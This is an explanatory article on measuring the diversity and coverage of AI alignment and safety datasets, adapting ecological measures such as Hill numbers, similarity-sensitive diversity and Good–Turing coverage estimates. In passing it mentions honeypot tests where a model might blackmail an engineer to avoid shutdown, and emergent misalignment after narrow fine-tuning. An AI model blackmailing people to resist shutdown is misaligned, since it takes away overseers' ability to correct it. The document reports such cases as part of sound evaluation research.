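# Measuring the Diversity of Alignment Datasets

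## What does it mean to call an alignment dataset diverse?

An alignment dataset is a collection of examples that developers use to train a model to behave safely, honestly or otherwise as intended, or to test whether it does. The term includes safety datasets, which collect harmful requests. Most of the models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text and increasingly operate other software. Developers often describe their data as diverse, or as covering the relevant risks, and support this with a list of categories, a single score or a coloured map of points. These describe different properties of the data, and a reader usually cannot tell from the word "diverse" which property the developer meant.

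Ecologists had the same trouble with species diversity. They proposed more and more measures until, in 1971, the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert declared it a "nonconcept" (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025, *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*). The field later moved towards agreement on one family of measures, the Hill numbers. Language research has not yet done so. Estève and colleagues collected 308 papers with "diverse" or "diversity" in the title and found that only about 60% measured diversity. Those that did used roughly 80 measures under more than 100 names.

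### What the datasets contain

The simplest alignment data pair a prompt with an answer for the model to imitate. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of this form at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In it, a user asks for help with a hard problem, such as arbitrating a copyright dispute over AI-generated content, and the answer includes reasoning about the ethics of the case.

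A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. If a user asks how to open a neighbour's lock, one answer might give instructions, while the preferred one declines and suggests phoning the neighbour. A training environment is a task in which the model acts and receives a score. For example, the model might manage a simulated inbox and lose points for reading private messages. A test set is only for measurement. Kutasov and colleagues test with "honeypots", fictional scenarios that give the model a chance to misbehave, for instance by blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down.

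Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a very large, general body of text. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model to make the dataset's answers more probable. Training on preference pairs usually takes more steps, which *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) describes. Developers first train a reward model, a separate model trained to score preferred answers above rejected ones. They then train the original model by trial and error to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and trains the original model directly on the pairs.

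A test is in-distribution when its items come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when its items differ in kind from that data. OOD generalization is a model's performance on OOD items. Janiak and colleagues trained models on safety examples from the PKU-SafeRLHF collection. They used held-out prompts from the same collection as an in-distribution test, and two other collections of harmful prompts, with 700 and 1,000 items, as OOD tests. The generalization gap is the difference between a model's success rates on in-distribution and OOD items. For example, a model that succeeds on 80% of in-distribution items and 65% of OOD items has a gap of 15 percentage points.

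"Different in kind" can mean several things. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) uses three sorts of held-out test. One presents new scenarios from the same benchmark, such as unseen text games in a test of power-seeking. Another switches to a different dataset, and the third changes the format, so that a model trained on ordinary prompts must work as an agent with tools. A model could easily pass one of these tests and fail another. The format matters in practice because, as Kutasov and colleagues report, nearly all the environments Anthropic used to teach Claude 4 harmlessness were conversations without tools.

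Training a model to behave well in one domain can improve its behaviour in others. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with health conversations that rewarded beneficial behaviour. The model then did better than a comparison model on alignment tests unrelated to health.

### Embeddings and correlation

Many diversity measures for text start from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. An embedding model produces these lists so that texts it treats as similar lie close together. "How do I pick a lock?" and "What opens a door without its key?" share hardly any words, but their embeddings should be close. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) used a model that turns each sentence into 384 numbers. Researchers commonly compare two embeddings by cosine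 similarity. If each embedding is drawn as an arrow from the same origin, cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Whether two examples count as similar depends on the embedding model. When Su and colleagues switched to a model built to capture writing style, the diversity measures no longer reflected differences in subject matter. A dataset of fraud requests written in forty different tones could look very diverse under such a model.

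To find out whether a diversity score goes along with anything useful, researchers compute a correlation. Pearson's coefficient, for paired values $x_i$ and $y_i$ with means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Pearson's correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and reaches either end only when the points lie on a straight line. Spearman's coefficient, written ρ, applies the same formula to ranks, so only the order matters. Suppose five training sets have diversity scores of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the models trained on them pass 50, 60, 64, 66 and 67% of a safety test. The pass rate rises with each increase in diversity, so Spearman's coefficient is 1. Pearson's is 0.91 because the gains get smaller.

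A high correlation in a small sample can arise by chance. Five of the 120 possible orders of five results give a Spearman coefficient of 0.9 or more, so about one in 24 meaningless diversity scores would correlate that strongly by luck. A high correlation also does not show that diversity caused the better results, because the more diverse datasets may also have been larger or better written.

### Four properties under one word

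Estève et al. and Su et al. both build on a framework that the policy researcher Andy Stirling published in 2007. Stirling sorts items into types, which are like species in ecology. In an alignment dataset, a type might be a harm category, a cluster of prompts or a kind of situation. Diversity then has three components: variety (the number of types), balance (how evenly the items are spread across them) and disparity (how different the types are from one another). Estève et al. illustrate each with animals. Twenty species are more diverse than ten. Three species with 100 animals each are more diverse than three with 150, 100 and 50. Five bird and five insect species are more diverse than ten insect species.

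Coverage, as distinct from diversity, is the share of a stated target, such as a list of risks or a population of situations, that a dataset represents. Estève and colleagues place comparisons with a reference set outside Stirling's framework because of this distinction. Other writers merge the two ideas. For example, *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey of training data, takes diversity to measure the "self-similarity" or "coverage" of data. A researcher can compute self-similarity from the dataset alone but needs to specify a target to compute coverage.

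Two invented safety datasets, each with 100 harmful requests, show that a dataset can rank higher on one of these properties and lower on another. Dataset A has 75 requests for phishing emails and five each about weapons, self-harm, stalking, medical misinformation and hate speech. Dataset B has 25 requests each about phishing, fake invoices, investment scams and identity theft. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, two unrelated harms differ by 0.8 and two kinds of fraud differ by 0.5. A bank wants to cover five risks, B's four plus money laundering. The maker of a general chatbot has a list of ten broad risks, which includes fraud as a single entry and A's five subjects other than phishing.

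| Property | Dataset A | Dataset B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of types | 6 | 4 | A |
| Evenness (share of the largest type; lower is more even) | 75% | 25% | B |
| Average difference between types | 0.8 | 0.5 | A |
| Coverage of the bank's list | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | B |
| Coverage of the chatbot maker's list | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | A |

The two coverage rows differ even though the items are the same. The count of types also depends on how items are labeled, since a curator who files every scam under "fraud" would count only one type in B. Even the ranking of the two datasets by difference can reverse. If one averages over all pairs of requests instead of all pairs of types, A scores about 0.34 and B about 0.38, because most pairs in A consist of two phishing requests. The average over requests therefore also depends on how evenly they are spread across types.

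Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures and found this kind of mixing in all of them. They built sequences of datasets in which only one of Stirling's components changed, then checked whether each measure put the datasets in the right order. To count as specific to one component, a measure needed a Spearman coefficient of at least 0.9 on that component and between −0.2 and 0.2 on the other two, and none met this standard. A score can therefore rise for several reasons, which can't be told apart from the score alone.

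In their opinion paper *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP*, Nguyen and Ploeger (2025) ask whether a larger dataset is more diverse. If diversity means the number of types, adding data generally increases it and never reduces it. If diversity means evenness, adding data can reduce it. For example, another 900 phishing requests would leave dataset B with the same four types but a lopsided distribution.

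### Data, outputs and annotators

The diversity of a dataset also differs from the diversity of what a model writes. A dataset could contain thousands of different prompts, all answered with the same stock refusal, and train a model to give monotonous answers. Janiak and colleagues measured the diversity of models' outputs by having each model answer the same prompt 16 times and comparing the answers. Their combined score barely differed between training methods, but its embedding-based part suggested that preference training generally makes answers more alike than supervised fine-tuning does. Much of the literature on diversity concerns outputs. Of the 188 papers in which Estève and colleagues found a measurement of diversity, 86 measured it in outputs.

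Diversity can also describe the people who label the data. Nguyen and Ploeger argue that annotators' backgrounds deserve more attention, because a majority vote can erase minority views, for example on what counts as hate speech. Who the annotators are affects whose judgement a model learns, but it does not determine which situations appear in the training data, since a very mixed group may label near-identical prompts.

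### From a claim to a measurement

In *Position*, Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) examined how dataset creators support claims of diversity. They reviewed 135 image and text datasets, published up to September 2022, whose creators presented them as more diverse or less biased. The creators meant different things by diversity. In 58 datasets it referred to what an item contains, such as its language or the objects in a picture; in 26, to where the items came from; in 18, to the subject area; in 16, to the people depicted; and in only two, to the annotators.

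Zhao and colleagues found that only 52.9% of the datasets they reviewed came with an explicit reason for wanting diverse data. Dozens of the papers lacked a concrete definition of diversity, meaning a consistent statement that lists what varies. Only 56.3% gave specifics about quality control. Some creators treated size as a substitute for diversity. The same description could also cover different amounts of variation. Two datasets were described as having diverse weather, but one had nine weather categories and the other had three.

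The remedy that Zhao and colleagues propose comes from measurement theory, which social scientists developed for abstract qualities that nobody can observe directly. It has three steps:

- **Conceptualize:** state exactly what should vary, and why.
- **Operationalize:** choose observable indicators and a way of collecting data that fits them.
- **Evaluate:** check reliability, whether a repeated measurement or collection gives consistent results, and validity, whether the result matches the definition.

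Their worked example is Segment Anything, a dataset of 11 million images whose creators claimed geographic diversity. The creators defined this partly by the country in each picture, which is clear enough. But they identified the country by running software over the captions, and this indicator can be wrong even if the definition is sound, because "Georgia" may be a country or an American state.

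To check that a measure is valid, Zhao and colleagues recommend comparing it with other measures of the same quality, which should agree with it, and with measures of unrelated qualities, which should not. Nguyen and Ploeger add a check of whether the measure can distinguish datasets already known to differ in diversity. They also ask researchers to define diversity for each study and justify their choice of measure. They object that average similarity between embeddings indicates how alike the items are but not what is missing. This limitation matters a great deal for safety data. They also warn against optimizing a diversity score blindly, because irrelevant texts can raise it.

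Both papers cover machine learning data in general, so their percentages describe the wider field rather than alignment datasets specifically. One of Zhao and colleagues' criticisms needs adjusting for alignment. They found that for 48.5% of the datasets, creators tested the performance of a newly proposed model, and they object that performance may rise for reasons unrelated to diversity, such as shortcuts the model has learned. That objection is right when the aim is to check whether a number measures diversity. But alignment developers also care how the trained model will behave, and an accurate measure of diversity that has no bearing on behaviour would be of little use to them.

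The behaviour that matters most occurs in situations the data doesn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot list every scenario in which Claude might go wrong and train on it. Training on good examples doesn't guarantee good behaviour in other contexts either. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) documents cases in gender equality, privacy and physical safety where training on aligned samples led models to repeat a behaviour in contexts where it was misaligned.

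*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) formalizes this by representing the intended behaviour as a population of requirements, each with its own situations, its own way of scoring failure and a threshold for acceptable failure. The aim is to minimize the probability that the model violates a requirement drawn at random from that population. For a self-driving car, avoiding rare hazards can be a requirement in its own right, so smooth driving on ordinary roads cannot make up for failing it. Developers then test the model on freshly drawn requirements and compare the result with its performance on those used in training. The guarantees hold only for the population the developers specify, and the paper leaves open how to choose requirements that capture what people want, which is again the problem of coverage.

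There is some evidence that measurements made before training can predict behaviour after it. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad conduct, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) used the model's internal activity to measure, before fine-tuning, how far each test prompt was from the centre of the training data. In all twelve settings, the more distant prompts led to less misbehaviour. However, this distance is between one prompt and a dataset, while a diversity score describes the dataset as a whole, so the result doesn't show whether diversity scores can predict behaviour too. Every diversity measure should be tested on whether it predicts how a model will behave in situations that its training data did not contain.

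## How do ecologists put a number on diversity?

Ecologists measure the diversity of species in a forest with arithmetic that works just as well for prompts in harm categories. It starts from the number of types $S$ and their shares $p_1, \dots, p_S$, which add up to 1. It assumes the shares are known. Estimating the types that a sample has missed is a separate statistical problem.

### Richness, entropy and the chance of a match

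Ecologists usually call variety (the number of types) "richness" and balance "evenness". Richness doesn't depend on how common each type is, so it can be uninformative. For example, there are eight species of great ape, but 99.99% of all great apes are human (Leinster, 2020, *Entropy and Diversity*). Two classic indices depend on both richness and evenness.

Shannon entropy comes from information theory:

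$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{S} p_i \ln p_i$$

The "surprise" of drawing type $i$ is $-\ln p_i$, which is large when the type is rare, and the entropy $H$ is the average surprise. With base 2 logarithms, entropy is the average number of well-chosen yes/no questions needed to identify the type of a random item. Identifying one of eight equally common types takes three questions, and one of sixteen takes four.

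The Simpson concentration, $\sum p_i^2$, is the probability that two items drawn at random with replacement are the same type. It falls as diversity rises, so many ecologists report the Gini–Simpson index, $1-\sum p_i^2$, instead.

It is misleading to read Shannon entropy or the Gini–Simpson index as an amount of diversity. Suppose two safety datasets of equal size each have ten equally common categories and share none of them. Pooling them gives twenty equally common categories, which most people would call twice as diverse. But Shannon entropy rises only from 2.30 to 3.00, and the Gini–Simpson index from 0.90 to 0.95.

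The distortion gets worse as the number of types grows. Newman and Peres-Neto, in *From metrics to meaning*, repeat the ecologist Lou Jost's example of a continent with 30 million equally common species that loses half of them. Entropy falls from 17.2 to 16.5, and the Gini–Simpson index from 0.99999997 to 0.99999993. Jost (2006) complains in *Entropy and diversity* that a researcher who sees entropy drop from 4.5 to 4.1 will usually call the difference small and go on to test its statistical significance. That drop is equivalent to going from 90 equally common species to 60.

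### Deriving the Hill numbers

Jost compares a diversity index to the radius of a sphere, which is an index of the sphere's volume but would be dangerous to use in place of the volume. To convert an index into a diversity, ecologists find the number of equally common types that would give the same index value.

If there are $D$ equally common types, each has a share of $1/D$ and the entropy is $\ln D$. Setting $\ln D = H$ gives $D = e^H$. For the Simpson concentration, $D$ equal shares give $D \times (1/D)^2 = 1/D$, so $D = 1/\sum p_i^2$. Richness is already a number of types. The same algebra works if any exponent $q \geq 0$ replaces the 2:

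$$D\left(\frac{1}{D}\right)^{q} = D^{1-q} = \sum_{i=1}^{S} p_i^q \quad\Longrightarrow\quad {}^qD = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{S} p_i^q\right)^{\frac{1}{1-q}}$$

The ecologist Mark Hill introduced this family in 1973, and its members now bear the name Hill numbers. Each is an effective number of types, and $q$ is its order. The formula breaks down at $q = 1$, where the exponent would be 1/0, but it has a limit there. The logarithm of ${}^qD$ is $\ln(\sum p_i^q)/(1-q)$. As $q$ approaches 1, both the top and the bottom of this fraction go to 0, and the ratio of their derivatives goes to $-\sum p_i \ln p_i$. Therefore

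$${}^1D = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{S} p_i \ln p_i\right) = e^H$$

Pooling two equally large datasets that share no types and have the same Hill number of order $q$ doubles that number. Because their diversities are equal, $\sum p_i^q$ has the same value $x$ in both. Pooling halves every share, so the sum becomes $2 \times (1/2)^q x = 2^{1-q}x$. Raising this to the power $1/(1-q)$ gives exactly twice the original diversity. Every Hill number falls by half in the example of the imaginary continent.

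The order $q$ sets how much rare types count. At $q = 0$, only the presence of a type matters, not its frequency. Order 1 weights each type in proportion to its frequency, while lower orders favour rare types and higher orders favour common ones. As $q$ goes to infinity, the Hill number approaches $1/\max p_i$, which depends only on the frequency of the most common type. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* describes a collection as diverse if its types are "on average rare", and $q$ determines the kind of average.

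Researchers in other fields use some of the same numbers under other names. *The definition and measurement of heterogeneity* equates order 1 with perplexity, a standard quantity in machine learning, and order 2 with what political scientists call the effective number of parties.

### A thousand prompts in ten categories

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts in ten harm categories. In an even version, each category has 100 prompts. In a lopsided version, one category has 910 and the other nine have 10 each.

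| Order | Even dataset | Lopsided dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (richness) | 10 | 10 |
| 1 (from Shannon entropy) | 10 | 1.65 |
| 2 (from Simpson concentration) | 10 | 1.21 |
| Infinity (largest category only) | 10 | 1.10 |

A developer could truthfully say the lopsided dataset covers ten categories of harm, but its diversity at order 2 is barely higher than that of a dataset with a single category.

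Suppose one of the small categories is biological weapons, and someone deletes its ten prompts. Order 0 drops from 10 to 9, order 1 from 1.65 to 1.57, and order 2 from 1.21 to 1.18. Anyone who tracked only order 2 would see a 2% change and could easily miss that the data no longer covered a catastrophic risk. Order 0 is the best of the three for detecting a missing category, but it would stay at 10 if the biological weapons category shrank from ten prompts to one. Orders 1 and 2 are useful for checking whether one kind of request dominates the data.

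None of these numbers accounts for severity. If the labels "spam" and "biological weapons" were swapped, every Hill number would stay the same. Leinster also derives measures that assign types different values, but to use them, a developer would first have to decide how much worse one harm is than another. For rare, severe harms, a list of prompt counts by category is more informative than any Hill number.

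A diversity profile is a graph of ${}^qD$ against $q$. It never rises as $q$ increases, and it is flat when all types are equally common. A steep fall between $q = 0$ and $q = 1$ indicates many rare types. In *Measuring diversity* (2012), Leinster and Cobbold recommend drawing the whole profile, but note that the values at $q = 0$, 1, 2 and infinity usually give a good idea of its shape.

If one profile lies wholly above another, the first community is more diverse at every order, but profiles often cross. For example, a dataset with three equally common categories has a diversity of 3 at every order, so it is less diverse than the lopsided dataset at order 0 but more diverse from about $q = 0.6$ onwards. Leinster and Cobbold found the same pattern in survey data from a Caribbean coral reef. Between 1996 and 2005 the reef lost three species, but its coral became more evenly spread among species.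 The profiles cross at about $q = 0.3$, and from order 1 upwards the later community was more diverse by two to three effective species.

Diversity profiles often cross in real data. Among 120 pairs of sites on the Norwegian seabed, at least 53 had profiles that crossed. Disagreement between indices was central to Hurlbert's critique in *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity* (1971). Leinster and Cobbold take this disagreement to mean only that profiles can cross, and they consider the crossing point informative.

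### When types resemble one another

Hill numbers treat any two types as completely different. Ten kinds of online fraud therefore count for as much as ten unrelated harms. Leinster and Cobbold remove this assumption with a table $Z$ of similarities, in which $Z_{ij}$ runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical) and every type has a similarity of 1 to itself. Their measure is

$${}^qD^Z = \left(\sum_{i} p_i\,(Zp)_i^{\,q-1}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-q}}, \qquad (Zp)_i = \sum_{j} Z_{ij}\,p_j$$

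with the first sum running over the types that are present. The quantity $(Zp)_i$ is the average similarity between type $i$ and a randomly drawn item, which they call the type's ordinariness. A type is ordinary if it is common or if it resembles common types. Diversity is the reciprocal of the average ordinariness, and $q$ again fixes the kind of average. At $q = 1$ the measure is again a limit, $1/\prod_i (Zp)_i^{p_i}$. If all different types have a similarity of 0, ordinariness is just $p_i$ and the formula gives the Hill numbers.

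Suppose the ten equally common categories are all kinds of fraud, with a similarity of 0.9 between any two. For any category, a random item has a 0.1 probability of belonging to it and a 0.9 probability of belonging to another, so the category's ordinariness is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.91$. The diversity at every order is $1/0.91$, or about 1.1, so the ten categories are only slightly more diverse than a single category.

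Taking similarity into account can never raise the diversity score. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026), which measures the diversity of places in AI-generated images with and without similarity, states this relation backwards.

At order 2 the formula has an especially simple meaning:

$${}^2D^Z = \frac{1}{\sum_{i,j} p_i Z_{ij} p_j}$$

The denominator is the expected similarity of two randomly drawn items. One can estimate it by averaging the similarity of many random pairs, without sorting the items into types. Leinster and Cobbold propose this for microbes, where biologists can compare DNA but often cannot say what a species is. Text is also hard to sort into types. The Vendi Score, a measure popular in machine learning, also uses pairwise similarities.

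The similarity table also limits how much a curator can change the result by relabelling. Leinster and Cobbold take three species with shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and split the largest into two equal halves. If the halves count as completely different, diversity of order infinity doubles from 1.67 to 3.33. With a similarity of 0.9 between them, it rises only to 1.75.

Accounting for similarity between species can also reverse a diversity ranking. In one survey of Ecuadorian butterflies, when all species were treated as completely different, the community in the treetops was more diverse than the one near the ground at every order up to about 5. But 72% of the treetop butterflies belonged to a single genus, compared with 41% of those near the ground. When Leinster and Cobbold gave species of the same genus a similarity of 0.5, the community near the ground was more diverse at every order above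 about 1.

### Does a new dataset add anything to a pool?

Ecologists who compare several sites use three quantities that Robert Whittaker named. Alpha diversity is the typical diversity within one site, and gamma diversity is the diversity of all sites pooled. Beta diversity measures how much the sites differ. With Hill numbers, beta is gamma divided by alpha. If the sites are equally large, beta ranges from 1, when they all have the same composition, to the number of sites, when they share no species.

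Jost averages the entropies of the sites, weighted by site size, and then converts the result into a Hill number. Averaging the Hill numbers directly can produce an alpha larger than gamma, which makes no sense.

Suppose a developer has the even dataset of 1,000 prompts in ten categories and considers adding another 1,000. The table gives the order-1 values for four candidates.

| Candidate dataset | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
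|---|---|---|---|
| The same ten categories, evenly filled | 10 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Five old and five new categories, evenly filled | 10 | 1.41 | 14.1 |
| Ten new categories, evenly filled | 10 | 2.00 | 20 |
| The same ten categories, 910 prompts in one | 4.1 | 1.46 | 5.9 |

The last candidate has a higher beta than the one with five new categories, even though it contains none. Beta rises with any difference in composition, including one that makes the pool less diverse. A developer can tell whether the new data add diversity by comparing gamma with the diversity of the original pool, which was 10. With the last candidate, gamma is 5.9.

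Beta also depends on the size of the collection being added. If the ten new categories came with only 100 prompts in total, beta at order 1 would be 1.36 instead of 2, though richness would still double. A small collection of otherwise missing harms can therefore look like a minor addition at order 1.

Raw indices do badly at this task. Jost imagines 50 equally common bird species in Costa Rica and 50 others in Indonesia. The average site should contain half of the pooled diversity, but the ratio of Shannon entropies is 0.85 and the ratio of Gini–Simpson indices is 0.99, which would wrongly imply that the two countries have nearly the same birds. The ratio of Hill numbers is 0.5 at every order. In real data on 11,696 butterflies from the treetops and undergrowth of a rainforest, the Gini–Simpson ratio was 0.95, while the corresponding ratio of Hill numbers was 0.59, close to the minimum of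 0.5 for two communities that share no species.

Some ecologists subtract alpha from gamma instead of dividing gamma by alpha, so that beta measures how much less diverse the average site is than the pool. Newman and Peres-Neto observe that raising a region's diversity from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 30 are equal gains by subtraction, but a doubling and a 1.5-fold increase by division. Jost considers the dispute partly resolved, because entropies add and the corresponding diversities multiply. However, unequal site sizes remain a problem for the Gini–Simpson index, for which researchers have proposed several incompatible definitions of alpha. Datasets in a pool are rarely the same size, so order 1 is the safer choice here.

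### What ecologists still dispute

Newman and Peres-Neto argue that the choice of $q$ is a value judgement. They imagine a biologist who must let developers build on one of two sites. One site has more species, and the other has fewer species but more even abundances. More data on abundances cannot settle which site is more diverse, because the answer depends on how much rare species should matter. Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree (2021) also leave the choice of $q$ to the researcher.

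That seems right when diversity is itself the goal, but when diversity is supposed to predict something else, evidence can inform the choice. Roswell, Harrison and Genung (2023) found that the strength, and even the direction, of the relationship between biodiversity and how well an ecosystem functions depends on the order of the Hill number. Someone who tests whether diverse training data improve a model should therefore choose the order in advance. Trying several and reporting the one that correlates best would make a chance result much more likely.

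Ricotta and Feoli (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Hill numbers everywhere. Does it make ecological sense?* They reject Jost's description of Hill numbers as "true" diversities and question whether doubling is always desirable. In their view, adding a species to a community of five species can matter far more than adding one to a community of 500. If a community has $S$ equally common species, adding another and keeping them all equally common raises a Hill number by 1, but raises Shannon entropy by about $1/S$ and the Gini–Simpson index by about $1/S^2$. Leinster proves that Hill numbers are the only measures with certain natural properties, but this is a reason to use them only if one wants those properties.

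The objection has some merit for training data, since a model may well learn less from the 500th kind of harmful request than from the sixth. But it doesn't affect rankings, because Shannon entropy and the Hill number of order 1 always put datasets in the same order. Both therefore have the same Spearman correlation with a model's behaviour, though their Pearson correlations can differ. Researchers can report the Hill number because people understand it and still use its logarithm to predict behaviour.

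Ricotta and Feoli also deny that any single measure can summarize a community, and Leinster and Cobbold agree with them on this point. Ecologists have not settled on a measure of evenness alone, either. One simple measure is the order-1 Hill number divided by richness, which is 0.165 for the lopsided dataset, but critics object that such ratios have no direct ecological meaning.

One objection to the similarity table is that its author can fill it with any values. Leinster and Cobbold accept that diversity is subjective in this sense, because it depends on which characteristics matter. Two strains of the malaria parasite can look almost identical across the whole genome but differ greatly in the few genes that determine how the immune system recognizes them, so a researcher interested in immunity should compare only those genes. By the same reasoning, the similarity of two harmful requests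 should depend on what a model has to learn to handle both, which nobody can determine from their wording alone.

Even after researchers agree on what to compare, they have to choose a scale. A common way to turn a distance $d$ into a similarity is $Z = e^{-ud}$, where the user picks the constant $u$. Ten equally common categories, each at a distance of 1 from all the others, have a diversity of 1.1 if $u$ is 0.1, 2.3 if $u$ is 1 and 6.9 if $u$ is 3. Researchers should report the scale with any similarity-sensitive score they publish, and use the same scale for every dataset they compare.

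## How can a sample reveal what it is missing?

Hill numbers take the share of each type as known. In practice a developer has only a sample, such as 1,000 prompts drawn from a much larger pool of user requests, and it will lack some of the pool's types. If a type makes up one request in a thousand, a sample of 100 has a 90% chance of missing it. A sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance, and a sample of 5,000 less than 1%. In general, if type $i$ has probability $p_i$, the expected number of types in a sample of $m$ items is

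$$S(m) = \sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^m\right]$$

This number keeps growing with $m$ until the rarest type has appeared. Chao, Gotelli and colleagues (2014) point out in *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers* that raw counts nearly always fall short of the true richness, because most species in a typical community are rare. A dataset of 50,000 prompts with 300 types may therefore come from a narrower source than one of 2,000 prompts with 200 types.

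### Comparing samples of different sizes

Rarefaction estimates how many types a large sample would have contained if it had been smaller. One could draw many random subsets and average their counts, but a formula gives the average directly. If a sample of $n$ items has $S_{\text{obs}}$ types, with $X_i$ items of type $i$, the expected count in a subset of $m$ items is

$$\hat{S}(m) = S_{\text{obs}} - \sum_i \binom{n-X_i}{m} \bigg/ \binom{n}{m}$$

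Each term of the sum is the probability that the subset leaves out type $i$ altogether.

Samples can be compared fairly at equal size or at equal coverage. A sample's coverage is the share of the population's probability that belongs to types already in the sample. In *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation*, Chao and Jost (2012) prefer equal coverage and illustrate the difference with beetles from two tropical sites, one in old forest and one in regrown forest.

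| Basis of comparison | Old forest | Regrown forest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything collected | 112 species (237 beetles) | 140 species (976 beetles) | 0.8 |
| Equal size (237 beetles) | 112 species | 70 species | 1.6 |
| Equal sample coverage (65%) | 112 species (237 beetles) | 31 species (56 beetles) | 3.6 |

The raw counts wrongly rank the regrown forest as richer in species than the old forest. Comparing samples of equal size corrects the order but understates the gap, because 237 beetles cover 85% of the regrown forest's population and only 65% of the old forest's. Comparing samples of equal coverage also preserves ratios. If one community consists of two copies of another, and the copies share no species, it comes out exactly twice as rich at equal coverage, but not at equal size.

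### The chance that the next item is new

While breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, the mathematician Alan Turing found a way to estimate a sample's coverage without knowing what the sample missed. His colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025) reports that Turing had a simple demonstration that the method works, but that Good later forgot the details.

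A short argument does the job. Suppose someone draws $n+1$ prompts independently from the same source. The last one is of a new type exactly when no other prompt in the set shares its type. Any of the prompts could equally well have come last, so the probability that the last is new equals the expected share of prompts whose type occurs only once. *Forking*, a paper on language-model training, states this as an exact identity (*Forking* (2026) applies it to the words that can continue a text):

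$$\frac{E[f_1(n+1)]}{n+1} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$$

Here $f_1(n+1)$ is the number of types that occur exactly once in $n+1$ draws. The right-hand side is the expected "missing mass" after $n$ draws, since each type contributes its probability multiplied by the chance that all $n$ draws missed it. With only $n$ draws, we estimate the missing mass as $f_1/n$ and the sample coverage as $1 - f_1/n$.

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 prompts and sorts them into 120 types, of which $f_1 = 40$ occur once and $f_2 = 20$ occur twice. The estimated missing mass is 40/1,000, or 4%, so sample coverage is about 96%. One of the approximate 95% confidence intervals that Chang and colleagues test has a half-width of $1.96\sqrt{f_1+2f_2}/n$, which puts the missing mass between 2.2% and 5.8%. A guarantee that holds for every possible distribution is much weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which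 uses the estimator for facts that appear once in training data, gives a formula that allows an error of up to 16 percentage points at this sample size.

Good and Turing's method also covers types that the sample does contain. Types seen exactly once account for roughly $2f_2/n$ of the probability, which is another 4% here. About 8% of requests would therefore belong to types with one example or none. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses this idea to measure deployment coverage, requiring a minimum number of examples in each situation. This suits training data because a model may learn very little from a single example. *Besting Good—Turing* (Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that estimates the probability of each individual type better than Good and Turing's, both in theory and in experiments.

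### How many types are missing?

Missing mass is a probability and doesn't say how many types share it. The statistician Anne Chao found a lower bound on that number, which ecologists call Chao1. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, explain it with the Good–Turing estimates. In the example, the 40 types seen once together hold about 4% of the probability, or 0.1% each. Types that never turned up should on average be no more common than that. The unseen types also hold about 4% in total, so there must be at least 40 of them. In symbols,

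$$\hat{S}_{\text{Chao1}} = S_{\text{obs}} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

If no type occurs exactly twice, $f_1(f_1-1)/2$ replaces the last fraction. For the 1,000 prompts, Chao1 gives about 160 types, with a 95% confidence interval from 138 to 208.

So the sample covers about 96% of the probability but lacks about a quarter of the types. Both can be true because coverage weights each type by how common it is, while richness counts every type once. One population that fits the data has 51 common types and 109 rare ones, each of which makes up 0.1% of requests. A sample of 1,000 requests would, on average, miss 40 of the rare types, include 40 once and include 20 twice.

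If that population had another 5,000 types, each with a probability of one in ten million, they would together make up 0.05% of requests, and a sample of 1,000 would more likely than not contain none of them. In that case the data would look the same, but the true number of types would be 5,160. Chao1 comes close to the true number only when the unseen types are about as common as those seen once. Coverage is much easier to estimate than richness because any number of types can share a very small total probability.

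The missing quarter of request types may matter more for safety than the 96% of requests that the sample's types cover. A service with a million requests a day would get 40,000 requests a day of types absent from the sample. Frequency among ordinary users is also a poor guide to risk. Few people ask for help with a biological weapon, and an attacker who finds a kind of request that the model handles badly can repeat it at will. Many of the missing types will be harmless, but the estimators cannot distinguish them from the dangerous ones.

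They can, however, indicate what further collection would achieve. By the standard extrapolation formula, another 1,000 prompts would raise the count from 120 types to about 145. Finding 95% of the estimated 160 types would take roughly 1,600 more prompts, and finding 99% would take about 3,200. The last two figures are shaky because ecologists advise against extrapolating richness far beyond twice the original sample size.

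### Software testing as species discovery

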